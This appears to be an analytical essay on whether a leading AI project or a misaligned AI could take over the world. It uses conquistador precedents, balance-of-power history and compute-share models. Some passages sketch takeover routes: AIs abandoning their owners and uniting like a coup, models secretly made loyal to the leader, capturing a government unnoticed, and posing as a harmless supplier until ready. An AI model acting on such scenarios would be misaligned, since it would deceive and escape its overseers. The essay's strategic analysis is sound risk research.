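Another reader thought that a misaligned AI (one with goals its developers didn't intend) might have an advantage only briefly, before people improved their methods or replaced it. It would have to act quickly, and a large transfer of power is hard to negotiate in a short time. If AIs came to own more than 95% of the world's capital but had no vote, they might also expect governments to confiscate it. Barnett found this more convincing than the other arguments for expecting a violent takeover, and suggested giving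 AIs legal rights so that they would have less reason to revolt.

Barnett's argument is strongest when power shifts slowly and both sides can enforce their agreements. The rivals' combined strength matters even if nobody fights, because it determines how much the leader must offer them and whether they can make the leader keep the agreement.

### The conquistadors

These calculations all assume that the leader must overpower its rivals with its own forces. Kokotajlo disputes this in *Cortes Pizarro and Afonso as precedents for takeover*. He was responding to a claim he had heard from Christiano, the researcher Katja Grace and others that taking over the world requires more power than everyone else combined. His counterexamples are three Spanish and Portuguese expeditions in the early sixteenth century.

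Hernán Cortés set out from Cuba for Mexico in 1519 with 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. Two years later he held Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor and went on to conquer Peru with a similarly small force. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers and was far outnumbered, but by 1513 he had completed his plan to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean so that Portugal could control the trade there.

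Kokotajlo thinks better technology was only part of the reason. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home. He believes the Europeans also had better strategy and diplomacy, because they had done this kind of thing before. They knew which promises they could break and whom they could turn against whom. An AI with a similar advantage in cunning might not need radically new weapons.

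Barnett objected that the main cause in the Americas was disease. Smallpox reached the Inca empire before Pizarro did. It killed the emperor and his heir, which started a civil war, and Barnett cited estimates that the disease killed 60% to 90% of the population within a few years. Smallpox also devastated Tenochtitlan, and Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* gives the epidemic as much weight as military resources and strategy in explaining the city's fall. Europeans had much less success inland in Africa until the late nineteenth century, and Barnett pointed out that the people there had immunity to Old World diseases.

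Kokotajlo replied that even if disease had removed 90% of the Aztecs' and Incas' strength, they would still have been far stronger on paper than the Spanish. Barnett objected that a country that loses 90% of its people keeps less than a tenth of its power, because its army and government stop working. Kokotajlo's better answer was Afonso, who had no epidemic to help him. Barnett pointed out that Afonso mostly captured ports rather than whole civilisations, though one of those ports, Malacca, was a city-state with a much larger army than his.

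Another reader thought Kokotajlo had underestimated the technology gap and quoted a military historian who considers Native American military technology thousands of years behind the Old World's. Kokotajlo then added a warning to his post, saying the argument might apply only "in times of chaos & disruption". He later read three histories of the conquests and withdrew the warning, saying his original claims were correct.

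The comparison between 600 Spaniards and an empire also leaves out most of the people who fought. Christianity Today's *Hernando Cortés* describes how he retook the capital with new Indian allies after a three-month siege. Kokotajlo acknowledged that the vast majority of fighters on both sides were Native Americans. Cortés won mainly by putting himself at the head of a large force. In the invented world, the project with 10 units would do something similar if it persuaded the rivals with 30 and 20 to help it defeat the leader, since together they would have 60 units against the leader's 40.

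Under the square law, the winners of that battle would have about 45 units left. If all three lost the same proportion, only 7 or 8 of those units would belong to the small project, which would still have to gain control of much stronger allies. Cortés established Spanish authority over the peoples who had fought beside him, helped by the fact that smallpox was killing them too and more Spaniards kept arriving. According to World History Encyclopedia, local government and permanent settlers had replaced the conquistadors by the middle of the sixteenth century. Cortés became so rich and popular that the Spanish crown reduced his power.

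The three cases are good evidence that a conqueror doesn't need to start with more than half of all resources. They are weaker evidence that a small project could take over the world, because each conqueror took only one region and had a state behind him that could send people to hold it. Afonso's example may be the most relevant to AI, because he controlled a rich trade by holding a few points it had to pass through, and chip production has similar bottlenecks.

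### Capturing a government

A small group can also take over a large organisation from the inside. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo explains that he and Christiano may have been talking past each other about companies. He was imagining a company that took over the US government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some illegal methods, all made more effective by AI, rather than one that went to war with it. He usually assumes that the company's own AIs have already taken over the company.

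A reader of his post about the conquistadors gave the example of the British East India Company, which sent Robert Clive to Bengal and told him to stay out of local politics. Clive instead made a deal with Mir Jafar, a commander in the ruler's army, who held back a large part of it at the Battle of Plassey in 1757. The company won, and eight years later it gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes. This added a state's revenue to its own, though the company had not been stronger than the state at the start.

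If OpenAI defeated Google DeepMind and captured all its chips intact, it would have only about 21% of the world's AI compute. A company that controlled the US government and could make the owners of America's chips obey would have more compute than all its rivals combined, without having to defeat any of them in battle.

The hard part of capturing a government from within is getting others to obey. Courts, state governments, voters, soldiers and the other AI companies could all refuse, so a group that captured only the president's office might find its orders ignored elsewhere. Capture becomes easier if AI does much of the work of officials and soldiers, because fewer people then have to agree. It also becomes easier if nobody notices until it is too late to object, an advantage an invading army doesn't have.

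A reader commenting on Kokotajlo's review suggested treating more than half of world output as an upper limit on what a takeover requires. An AI with that much could probably win by military force, but persuasion or manipulation might let it succeed with much less. On this view, the combined test describes what a project needs if it has no cleverer method. Kokotajlo agreed that it isn't obvious a good measure exists, but thought one could make progress by listing the skills that might lead to a takeover and measuring each separately.

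### Whose side the compute is on

If a rival rents its models from the leader, the AI running on the rival's compute may not do what the rival wants, so that compute may not count toward the rival's strength. Suppose the three rivals in the invented world use the leader's models on some of their chips, and the leader has secretly made those models loyal to itself. If just over 10 of the rivals' 60 units changed sides, the leader would have more than 50, enough to outmatch the rest combined. If the models merely stopped working, the leader would have to disable more than 20 units to do the same.

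The rivals could reduce this risk by keeping models of their own or by using several suppliers, though either would mean doing some work with worse models if the leader's were better. They could also switch off any chips they own, but they may not be able to switch off chips they rent. If a project could control the models it had sold, its share of sales could be a better measure of its power than its share of compute. But a developer that can't reliably align its models with its own wishes might not be able to give them a secret loyalty either.

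In that case the models might act for themselves. Kokotajlo describes a scenario in which powerful AIs abandon their owners and form a new coalition, much as officers from different regiments might join a coup. In the invented world, the AIs of the three rival projects would together have 60 units and pass the combined test, although none of those projects passes even the largest-rival test. If the leader's AI joined them, they would have all 100 units, however evenly people had divided the compute among themselves.

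Barnett doubts that AIs would unite so readily. Different companies train their models separately, and even copies of the same model might have different goals if each cared about its own interests. He expects AIs to gradually get better at cooperating, so people would notice the danger and could respond before it became extreme. He also expects each alliance to include both people and AIs. A reader replied that two AIs could combine by training a new model with their pooled compute, data and algorithms. Barnett answered that this wouldn't ensure that the new model pursued both AIs' goals, as a merger of interests would require.

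The AIs might not need to be very united. Cortés invaded Mexico against his superiors' wishes and had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him. Kokotajlo takes this as a sign that AIs could take over even while competing fiercely with each other. In that case, they would have to settle which of them was in charge. Pizarro and his fellow conquistadors fought a civil war over this before they had finished conquering Peru.

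## Whether rivals would combine in time

The conquistadors could fight each other and still win because the peoples they were conquering never all united against them. The leader in the invented world has to pass the combined test if its three rivals unite, but it may need little more than the largest-rival test requires if they stay apart. Political scientists call it balancing when weaker powers join against the strongest one, and they have argued for decades about how often it happens.

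### What a coalition has to get done

The rivals have to notice that someone is pulling ahead. A lead in chips is fairly easy to see, but a lead in algorithms isn't. AI companies keep some of their best models to themselves, so a rival that judged the leader by its public products might think it was two months behind when it was really six.

The rivals also have to agree that the lead threatens them, which is difficult if they profit from it. A leader that sells its AI makes its customers richer. Google and Amazon would lose money on their stakes in Anthropic if they helped to hold it back. Once the rivals agree, they still have to divide the cost, trust one another with their models and chips, and act before the leader is too strong to stop.

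Countries have usually been slow to combine against a stronger rival. France and Russia became allies in 1894, Britain settled its disputes with France in 1904, and it reached an agreement with Russia in 1907. The grouping that fought Germany in 1914 took 13 years to assemble. If AI made everything happen 10 to 100 times faster, the same process would take between about seven weeks and 16 months. A leader that had 40% of the compute and improved its algorithms twice as fast as everyone else would need 2.7 months to outmatch all of them combined in effective compute.

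### Who pays

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why groups often fail to do things that would benefit all their members. If the rivals stop the leader, they all stay independent, including any that did nothing to help. Each would therefore prefer to leave the work to the others, which economists call free-riding.

Suppose every unit the rivals spend on stopping the leader saves them five units of expected losses in total, divided in proportion to their size. The rival with 30 gets back 2.5 units for each unit it spends, and the rival with 20 gets back about 1.7, so both have a reason to contribute. The rival with 10 gets back only about 0.8, so it does better by leaving the work to the others. If there were ninety rivals of equal size, each would get back less than 0.06, so none would spend anything.

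Many small rivals can make the combined test hard to pass, but they are also the least likely to combine unless someone can force them to contribute. Three or four large rivals are more likely to combine, because each bears a large part of the loss if nobody acts.

A rival can also leave the fighting to whoever the leader attacks first. Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder call this buck-passing in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990), and they think it depends on whether governments expect attackers or defenders to have the advantage. In 1914 most expected attackers to win quickly, so each had to support its allies at once or risk losing them. In the 1930s Britain, France and the Soviet Union thought defenders could hold out for a long time, and each hoped the others would do the fighting against Germany, which defeated France in six weeks in 1940.

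Whether buck-passing would work in the invented world depends on how losses add up in a fight. If the rival with 20 leaves the rival with 30 to fight alone, the leader has 10 units left under the linear law, and the rival with 20 can beat it. Under the square law, the leader has about 26 left and wins again. No AI projects would have fought a war yet, so the rival would have to guess which law applied. If everyone expected attackers to win, a coalition might form quickly, but one member's quarrel with the leader could then draw them all into a war.

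### Joining the leader instead

Weaker powers sometimes side with the strongest one, which political scientists call bandwagoning. They may fear the strongest power or want a share of what it wins.

The leader in the invented world needs to recruit only one large rival, either the one with 30 units or the one with 20, to form a group with more than half of all compute. The rivals can exceed half only if all three combine, because the two largest together have exactly half, 50 units. Those two would still outmatch the leader, 50 to 40, but if either dropped out, the remaining rivals could at best tie with it.

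The leader can also offer one rival more than the coalition can. Suppose the winners of a war divide the losers' compute and, for simplicity, the fighting destroys nothing. If the three rivals beat the leader and share its 40 units in proportion to their size, the rival with 20 ends up with about 33. The leader could instead offer that rival half of the other two rivals' 40 units, which would bring it to 40. But the leader would then have 60 and could take the rest at any time, so the offer is attractive only to a rival that trusts the leader or expects to lose anyway.

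### Leaks and the trading economy

In the 2019 exchange, Kokotajlo doubted that a coalition would stop the leading project. He argued that the second- to tenth-strongest countries could always gang up on the strongest and beat it, but usually don't. He expected some AI projects to become allies, but thought they would form two or three coalitions of almost equal strength.

He also thought that a large coalition would leak its secrets. A single company can, with difficulty, keep its trade secrets from the rest of the economy, but he didn't see how the rest of the economy could keep secrets from a powerful company. Some of the coalition's many members would leak or sell them, and the leader would get the coalition's discoveries as well as its own. To prevent this, the coalition would have to stop everyone from dealing with the leader, and if it had that much political power, it could shut the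 leader down instead. Otherwise it would have to restrict its secrets to a few chief executives and boards.

A coalition's ability to keep secrets depends heavily on how many members it has. If each member has a 95% chance of keeping a secret for a year, three members have an 86% chance of all keeping it, and a hundred have less than a 1% chance. But a coalition can survive some leaks. Suppose projects make discoveries in proportion to their compute and never duplicate each other's work. The leader makes 40 a year and keeps them secret, while the coalition makes 60 and shares them among its members. If the leader also learns a fraction q of the coalition's discoveries, it gains 40 + 60q a year, so it outpaces the coalition only if q is above a third. The coalition's secrecy therefore has to be fairly good, but it can be much worse than the leader's.

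Christiano didn't think rivals would need to organise a coalition. He argued that a leader that hoards its technology falls behind companies that sell theirs. The leader can use other companies' technology too, but it has to sell something to pay for it. If he is right, the ordinary trading economy already acts as the coalition. He expected that economy to look much as it does now, except that less income would go to workers.

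Trade can keep a leader from outgrowing everyone else. It avoids the free-rider problem because everyone trades for their own profit, and nobody has to notice the leader or agree that it is dangerous. But for the same reason, trade does nothing to stop a leader from attacking, and it gives the others no way to fight the leader together. Members of the trading economy will keep selling chips to the leader as long as it is profitable, and nobody among them decides when to stop.

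The two also disagreed about spying. Christiano thought AI would speed up research more than it sped up spying, so spying would matter less. Kokotajlo accepted the premise but thought spying would matter more, because each stolen secret would be worth more. Both could be right, since stolen secrets might account for a smaller share of a project's progress while each theft did more damage. Kokotajlo later said, in the discussion of the Forethought essay, that secrets are safer once only AIs know them. That would also apply to a coalition, which weakens his earlier argument that coalitions leak too much to compete.

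Another participant questioned whether the future economy would resemble today's. If world output grew a hundredfold and the revenue of companies like Google, TSMC and OpenAI grew fifty times more than that of typical companies, a few boards could have more control over the future than any board has now. The trading economy would then depend on the decisions of a handful of companies, some of which might prefer to join the leader.

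### How often countries have balanced

The theory of balancing comes mainly from European history, where coalitions stopped Louis XIV, Napoleon and Germany. In *Hegemonic Threats and Great-Power Balancing in Europe, 1495–1999* (2005), Jack Levy and William Thompson tested it by comparing the leading state's share of the great powers' military strength on land with the alliances that other great powers formed against it. They found that coalitions became likely once the leading state had about a third or more of the total, but that there was no general tendency to ally against the strongest state.

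If military strength followed compute, the leader in the invented world would already be above that level. With its rivals in their proportions of 3 to 2 to 1, it would overtake the largest of them at a third of total compute, so it would become a likely target at about the same time as it became the strongest. It would need at least 38% to beat its rivals one at a time under the square law. Until it had more than half, it could frighten them but not defeat them all at once.

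Even in Europe, coalitions could take a long time to form. *Balancing, Stability, and War* argues that Napoleon threatened other states at least as much as the Soviet Union did in the Cold War, but that they failed to balance against him until 1813–1815. Fiammenghi (2011), in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, notes that Austria fought France almost alone in 1809, although it wanted allies, and that many smaller states joined Napoleon out of fear or for territory. But Fiammenghi thinks it is a mistake to count how many states balance, because Denmark's choice made little difference to France's security, while the choices of Austria, Britain and Russia made a great deal.

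The same is true of compute. The rival with 10 units can sit out a conflict without changing which side is larger, but if the rival with 30 or the one with 20 sits out, the larger side changes. France's enemies also had more than a decade of separate defeats before they combined and won. If AI projects had to learn to combine while events moved at 10 to 100 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, one defeat might leave them too little time to rebuild.

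By contrast, Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, found that over five centuries states allied with the leading sea power more often than against it, and in larger alliances. When power at sea was more concentrated, fewer and smaller coalitions formed against the leader. Levy and Thompson argue that other great powers had less to fear from sea powers, which cared more about access to markets than about taking their territory.

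An AI company that sells its models worldwide looks more like a sea power than a land power. Its customers may see it as a supplier and let it grow past half of all compute, in which case it would pass the combined test without having faced a coalition. But a navy can't easily occupy inland territory, whereas an AI that writes a country's software might also be able to disable its army. A leader that planned a takeover would have good reason to act like an ordinary supplier until it was ready.

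Resistance may also stop making sense once one side is strong enough. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue in *World Out of Balance* (2008) that the United States had become too strong for others to balance. In 2006 it accounted for about 46% of the world's military spending and about two thirds of what the seven major powers spent together. It therefore outspent the other six combined, which were the countries most likely to lead a coalition, but not quite the rest of the world. Any state that tried to organise opposition would have had to sacrifice a lot and face American punishment, with little hope of success.

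Fiammenghi combines these findings in a single curve. When a state is weak, more power makes it safer, because its enemies find it too much trouble to unite and its allies welcome the help. Beyond a certain point, more power makes it less safe, because its allies start to fear it, some of them leave, and neutral states join the other side. Germany was more secure in 1887, when it was at the centre of a web of agreements, than in 1908, when it was much stronger. If a state becomes so strong that no coalition could defeat it, the others give up and side with it. Rome and Macedon grew too strong for the Greek cities to stop.

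The point at which the others give up is essentially the point at which the leader is stronger than all of them combined, provided that "stronger" means stronger in a war and not just richer. The leader is in danger from when the others start balancing against it until it reaches that point, so it would want to get there quickly. Fiammenghi notes that balancing fails if a state rises too fast for effective opposition. Countries have usually needed years of conquest or building to cross that gap, but an AI project with a lead in algorithms might cross it in a few months, perhaps before its rivals knew it had started.

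Outside Europe, the record of balancing is worse. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, report eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years. They found that lasting domination by one state was common, and that where it didn't occur, balancing was seldom the main reason. The full studies are in Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), *The Balance of Power in World History*, and include Assyria, Persia and the Greek cities, Rome, ancient India and China, the Americas, and East Asia.

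The Chinese case is the closest to a leader that outmatches its largest rival but not all its rivals combined. In the third century BC, six large states could have outmatched the kingdom of Qin together, and they formed alliances against it. Qin bribed their ministers and made separate deals with some of them while it fought others. Between 230 and 221 BC, it conquered all six, one by one.

Eight cases can't give a reliable probability, and researchers who chose other periods might have found more successful coalitions. In several of these systems, the arrival of new powers from outside or the leader's inability to govern what it had conquered prevented domination. But an AI project trying to take over the whole world would face no outsiders, and obedient AI administrators could make conquered territory easier to govern.

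*W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a review of four books on the subject by the political scientist Daniel Nexon, concludes that the stronger versions of balancing theory can't survive the evidence, though a weak version might. Kokotajlo was therefore right that ganging up on the strongest country isn't the norm. But he was arguing about a leader that seemed likely to take over the world, and the European evidence suggests that land powers that seemed likely to do so often did provoke a coalition. A leader therefore can't safely assume that passing the largest-rival test is enough, though its rivals can't count on uniting if it passes.

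### Pooling chips and models

AI companies can pool chips without moving them, since one company can rent its data centres to another, as SpaceX did with Colossus 1. But many chips are busy serving customers under contract. Google's chips also need different software from Nvidia's, and a training run spread over distant data centres loses time sending data between them. Companies also can't simply add their trained models together, so they would have to choose one to run on everyone's chips, and the other companies would have to give up their own.

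Rivals could gain more by sharing algorithms than by sharing chips. If the three rivals are two, six and twelve months behind the leader in algorithms, sharing their best ones without moving any chips raises their combined effective compute from about 32 units to about 45, compared with the leader's 40.

But all the knowledge would come from the largest rival, whose share of the rivals' effective compute would fall from about 70% to 50% after sharing. If the coalition later broke up, the largest rival would have given away most of its advantage over two competitors. It would also have to trust their security, because a thief could steal the shared methods from whichever member guarded them worst.

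American competition law also makes it harder for rivals to combine. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but it usually lets a company grow as large as it can by making better products. A leader can therefore outgrow its rivals more easily than they can agree on how to stop it. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption for talks about safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

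The suit concerns public support for a slowdown, which is very different from pooling chips or merging. But companies that face a lawsuit over their public statements will probably be more cautious about private talks. Still, companies that register a joint research venture with the government face lower damages if sued, and the Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements that give their members a defence against antitrust suits. So rivals in the United States could combine quickly if the government wanted them to. They could not count on the government's help if the leader had captured it or if it relied on the leader for its weapons.

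### Alliances between countries

Governments don't need a competition authority's permission to combine. But the compute alliance that Phillips-Robins and colleagues proposed in June 2026 would include the leading country. They want the United States, which already has more AI compute than all other countries combined, to build a loose network of democracies that can stay ahead of China. Leading sea powers have often recruited partners too.

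The United States has reasons to want the proposed coalition. It generates less than half as much electricity as China, while the coalition, including India, would generate more than China. Allies also supply machines and memory that American chip designers can't quickly replace. The Trump administration has started Pax Silica, an initiative to secure parts of this supply chain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that if the United States doesn't lead, its allies may make their own arrangements with China or form rival blocs. France and the United Arab Emirates are already planning a joint data-centre project worth over $30 billion.

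A coalition against the leader would look more like the one Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described to 80,000 Hours in 2026. He considered what "middle powers", rich countries other than the United States and China, would need to build their own frontier model. Ideally the project would include the European Union, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan. He estimated that it would cost $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, less than Meta's forecast capital spending for 2026.

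Leicht's design is partly meant to prevent free-riding and defection. Every member would pay its whole contribution on the first day and could never get it back. The money would go to an organisation built like a private AI company, which would hire engineers from existing labs at very high salaries. Each government would appoint one person who understood the technology to deal with the organisation, so that it wouldn't need to negotiate every decision with a dozen ministries.

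He still expected some countries to stay out from the start. Britain, South Korea and Japan have good relations with the United States and might prefer to protect their own access to American models. The project would then have to start with Canada, as much of Europe as possible, and perhaps Australia and New Zealand, in the hope that the others would join later. This makes Olson's problem harder, because countries that stay out may get a reward from the leader as well as a free ride.

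The United States could also punish those that joined by imposing tariffs on unrelated goods or by no longer sharing intelligence, which Europe needs because of the war in Ukraine. Leicht thinks the project would need about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips (roughly 7 million H100-equivalents, more than Google owned at the end of 2025). It would also need American coding agents (AI systems that write software) until it could build its own. The American government could block access to both the chips and the agents.

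The coalition would have leverage of its own. The Netherlands has ASML, South Korea makes much of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and Japan makes other essential chipmaking equipment. Together, these countries could offer to keep supplying American chipmakers in exchange for some of the chips. But Leicht expects two of the three to stay out. He also suggests that Americans might let the project buy chips because they didn't expect it to succeed.

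Time is the biggest problem. Leicht thought a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the cost, as the labs pulled further ahead and chips became scarcer. By the time governments had agreed on $600 billion, the project might need $1 trillion. Building at home would slow the coalition further. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes about 42 months to build in Germany, 40 in South Korea and 34 in Britain, compared with 24 in the United States. More than a year after the European Union announced its programme of large AI data centres, nobody had begun building any of them.

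Leicht concluded, "It's probably not going to work." He would rather have middle powers build data centres for American companies in return for guaranteed access to the companies' models, and make themselves indispensable in manufacturing. He would support the larger project if the United States refused such deals and governments became willing to pay for it. Under his preferred policy, the weaker countries would in effect side with the strongest while trying to keep some bargaining power.

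Countries can also prepare to balance without announcing it. Layne describes "economic prebalancing", in which states avoid an early arms race with the United States and first try to close the economic and technological gap. China's investment in its own chip industry fits this description. Prebalancing is less likely to provoke the leader than an open alliance, but it takes years and is useful only if the leader's advantage doesn't become decisive in the meantime.

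### Bargaining at AI speed

AI might help rivals agree faster. It could draft treaties, work out ways to divide the cost and answer each government's objections overnight. It could also help them trust each other. Two projects could let an AI inspect their code and records and report only whether either had broken the agreement. Unlike a human inspector, the AI could then erase its memory of everything it had read. But both projects would have to trust the inspector, and the most capable AI available might belong to the leading project.

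Other trends make cheating harder to detect. As algorithms improve, a dangerous model needs fewer chips, and a project can run its AI workers in many small data centres. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop them. Western intelligence agencies underestimated the programme until people who had worked on it defected. An automated programme would need far fewer people, so it would have fewer potential defectors.

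AI would also speed up the leader. Suppose forming a coalition takes 24 months, with 12 spent on analysis and negotiation that AI can do ten times faster and 12 on votes, elections and construction that AI can't speed up. With AI, the total falls to about 13 months. But if AI also shortens the leader's path to a decisive advantage from 30 months to 3, the coalition will be ready ten months too late instead of six months early.

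Rivals could save time by agreeing in advance to share their methods and chips automatically if any project passed, say, a third of the world's compute. A compute threshold would be easier to check than one based on algorithms, though it would miss a leader whose advantage was mostly in software. Members would still be tempted to break the agreement, particularly if the leader made them a good offer. Having them contribute in advance, as in Leicht's proposal, would help.

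### Fifty-one against forty-nine

A group with the power to exclude everyone else may hesitate to use it because its own members could be excluded next. In the Forethought essay, Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of world output. If larger economies grow faster, 51 of them can form a trading bloc and leave the other 49 far behind. But then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. If bare majorities kept doing this, the bloc would shrink to 14, 8, 5, 3 and finally 2. A random member of the original 51 would have about a 4% chance of being in the final pair.

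People who foresaw this might prefer a world where nobody excluded anyone. For the same reason, rivals might refuse to join a coalition against a leader, and a leader's partners might refuse to help it gain more than half.

But foresight doesn't necessarily protect everyone. Suppose nobody will join a bloc if they might be excluded from it later. Two equal people are safe together, because neither has more than half. Three aren't, because two of them can exclude the third and then be safe. Four are safe, because if three of them excluded the fourth, one of the three would be next, and none of them would risk that. By the same reasoning, groups of 8, 16, 32 and 64 are safe, so 64 of the 100 people could exclude the other 36 without fearing a further split. This arrangement is fragile, though, because if 32 of them grew slightly faster than the other 32, they would have more than half and could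 break away.

Davidson suggests several other ways a winning bloc could form. Its members might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do. They might be able to use AI to make binding promises never to split. A shared ideology, such as a commitment to democracy, might hold them together, because no smaller group would have a similar reason to exclude the rest. And if the bloc were a single country, its government could stop 51% of the economy from breaking away. He finds the last two most convincing. A country with more than half of world output is therefore in a better position than an alliance with the same share.

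In the invented world, the three rivals would have 60 units after excluding the leader, and the largest of them would hold exactly half. If it then grew slightly faster than the other two, it could exclude them as well. The rival with 20 would be in even more danger if it joined the leader, which would have two thirds of their combined compute. If it joined neither side, the leader would have 40 units and the other two rivals would have 40 between them. Both sides would need its help, and it would probably be safest staying neutral while they remained tied.

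## What rivals can do with the remaining compute

Rivals can do much to make themselves harder to attack without forming an alliance. In the invented world, they have the 60 units of compute that the leader doesn't hold to use for this.

AI can look for flaws in a program, write a repair and check that the repair breaks nothing else. It can monitor a network's activity records and disconnect a machine that behaves oddly. It can compare genetic material from sewage or hospital air with known viruses to spot an outbreak early, though only where someone has installed the sampling equipment. It can design countermeasures such as vaccines, which then need trials and factories.

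Rivals can also use their compute to catch up in research, but that leaves fewer chips for defence. Suppose AI does all the research, its pace is proportional to compute, and the three rivals pool their results. If they use a third of their 60 units for defence, they have 40 left for research, as many as the leader, and their lag stays the same. If they use half, they fall another month behind every four months. If they use none, they need at least a year to close a six-month gap, and they are undefended for all of that time.

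### A condition for successful defence

Let R be the rivals' total compute, f the fraction of it they turn to defence, and d the number of units of attack that one unit of defence offsets. A leader that puts all its compute, L, into an attack gets through if

L > d × f × R.

In the invented world, the leader's 40 units of compute beat the rivals' 60 only if d × f is below two thirds, where d is the number of units of attack that one unit of defence offsets and f is the share of their compute that the rivals commit to defence. If d is 1, the rivals have to commit 40 units to hold the leader off. If d is 3, they need only about 13. If d is one half, all 60 units offset only 30 units of attack, so the leader wins whatever the rivals do.

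The combined test is the special case in which d and f are both 1. For other values, a leader can win with less than half of all compute if its rivals are slow to defend themselves, or lose with more than half if defence is easy. For example, if d is 3 and the rivals commit half their compute, the leader needs 60% of the world's total.

How much the rivals commit depends on what they stand to lose. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models one attacker and one defender whose chances depend on the difference between their efforts. The result depends on each side's cost of effort relative to its stake, which is what the defender would lose or the attacker would gain. If this ratio is lower for the defender, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it away. If it is higher for the defender, the defender has to do all it can and the attacker still presses on.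 Rivals facing conquest have a great deal to lose, so f could become large once they understood the danger.

Rivals would need time to move that much compute to defence. Most of a company's chips may be serving customers, and taking them away would break contracts, cut off revenue and perhaps stop services that hospitals or banks rely on. If the rivals could switch 6 units a week to defence, with d at 1, they would need almost seven weeks to reach 40. With three weeks' warning, they would have only 18 units ready. They would do much better to start early, because flaws they have already repaired no longer need chips.

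Rivals with weaker models also get less from each chip. If the leader's algorithms are six months ahead and efficiency grows sixfold a year, its 40 units do as much work as about 98 of the rivals' units. Even if the rivals put all 60 of their units into defence, they can offset that only if d is above 1.6.

### Three kinds of shared protection

The analysis so far assumes that the rivals' defences add up, but a single rival might protect everybody through its work or endanger everybody through its neglect. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes three ways in which separate contributions can combine into a shared good. The amount of the good can equal the sum of the contributions, the largest of them (best shot) or the smallest (weakest link).

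Varian illustrates these with a city wall. If everyone works on one wall of even height, its strength depends on their total effort. If each person builds a separate stretch, attackers climb over the lowest. If the city has several walls, one inside another, only the highest matters.

The table shows how strong an attack the rivals can withstand if they put all their compute into defence and d is 1. The last column is for 90 rivals with 1 unit each, facing a leader with 10 units.

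| How defences combine | Example | Invented world | Ninety small rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Searching for flaws together | 60 | 90 |
| Best shot | A published software repair | 30 | 1 |
| Weakest link | One breach endangers all | 10 | 1 |

The combined test applies when defences add up, and the hypothetical leader's 40 units are too few to pass it. The largest-rival test applies when the best single defence protects everyone, and 40 units are enough. They are also enough when one breach endangers everyone, because the leader then only has to outmatch the weakest rival. In that case the rivals with 30 and 20 units could break through as well, so the leader isn't the only danger.

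Real defences mix the three kinds. *Decentralisation Conscious Players And System Reliability* (2022) gives software as an example. Security depends on the weakest link when a careless developer introduces a bug, on total effort when many people test the program, and on the best shot when one good architect designs it. A published patch protects only those who install it. The WannaCry attack disabled computers in British hospitals in May 2017, two months after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited.

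The rivals can improve a weakest-link defence by helping the weakest rival. If the rival with 30 units gave 10 to the smallest, all three would have 20 and the weakest link would be twice as strong. They could then withstand the leader if d was above 2. The largest rival would be strengthening a competitor, but its extra units would otherwise do nothing for its own safety.

The three kinds also differ in how strongly they encourage free-riding. In Varian's model, when efforts add up, only the defender with the most to gain relative to its costs makes any effort. If the rivals' possible losses are proportional to their size, the one with 30 units makes all the effort. In the weakest-link case, everyone matches the least willing defender, because doing more would be wasteful and doing less would put them in danger. Adding members with varying costs makes a total-effort system more reliable,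 since someone with very low costs may join, but it makes a weakest-link system less reliable.

Hirshleifer found that groups fall short of the ideal amount of protection least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed in laboratory experiments that free-riding follows this order. So the rivals might neglect published software repairs, even though these would help everyone. They have better reasons to maintain their own part of the shared defense, but a small rival willing to do so may not have enough chips.

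### When both sides have more compute

Both tests compare shares of compute, so doubling everyone's compute wouldn't change who passes, though it could change who wins. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, study what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. They find that in two quite different kinds of conflict, this growth first helps the attacker and later the defender.

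One scenario is an invasion across a front. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates on a few points. Only so many troops can usefully fight at any one point. In the main example, the front has ten points, at most one unit can fight at each, and the attacker needs twice the defender's strength to break through.

If both sides have one unit, the attacker sends it all to one point, where it meets a tenth of a unit of defenders, and 0.8 units get through. If both have three units, 1.2 get through. If both have five, the defender has half a unit at every point, and no attackers get through. The attacker depends on gaps in the defense, which the defender can fill once it has enough troops.

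The other conflict is the search for software flaws. An attacker wants a zero-day, a flaw that it knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a system has N flaws, both sides find them at random, and each unit of effort finds one. If the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, the expected number of zero-days is

A × (N − D) / N,

where neither A nor D can exceed N.

Suppose the invented world's software has 100 flaws, each unit of compute finds one, and the rivals search together without duplicating work. The table shows what happens as everyone's compute grows by the same factor.

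| Everyone's compute | Leader finds | Rivals find | Flaws only the leader knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 10 | 15 | 8.5 |
| A half | 20 | 30 | 14 |
| As in the example | 40 | 60 | 16 |
| One and a half times | 60 | 90 | 6 |
| Double | 80 | 100 | 0 |

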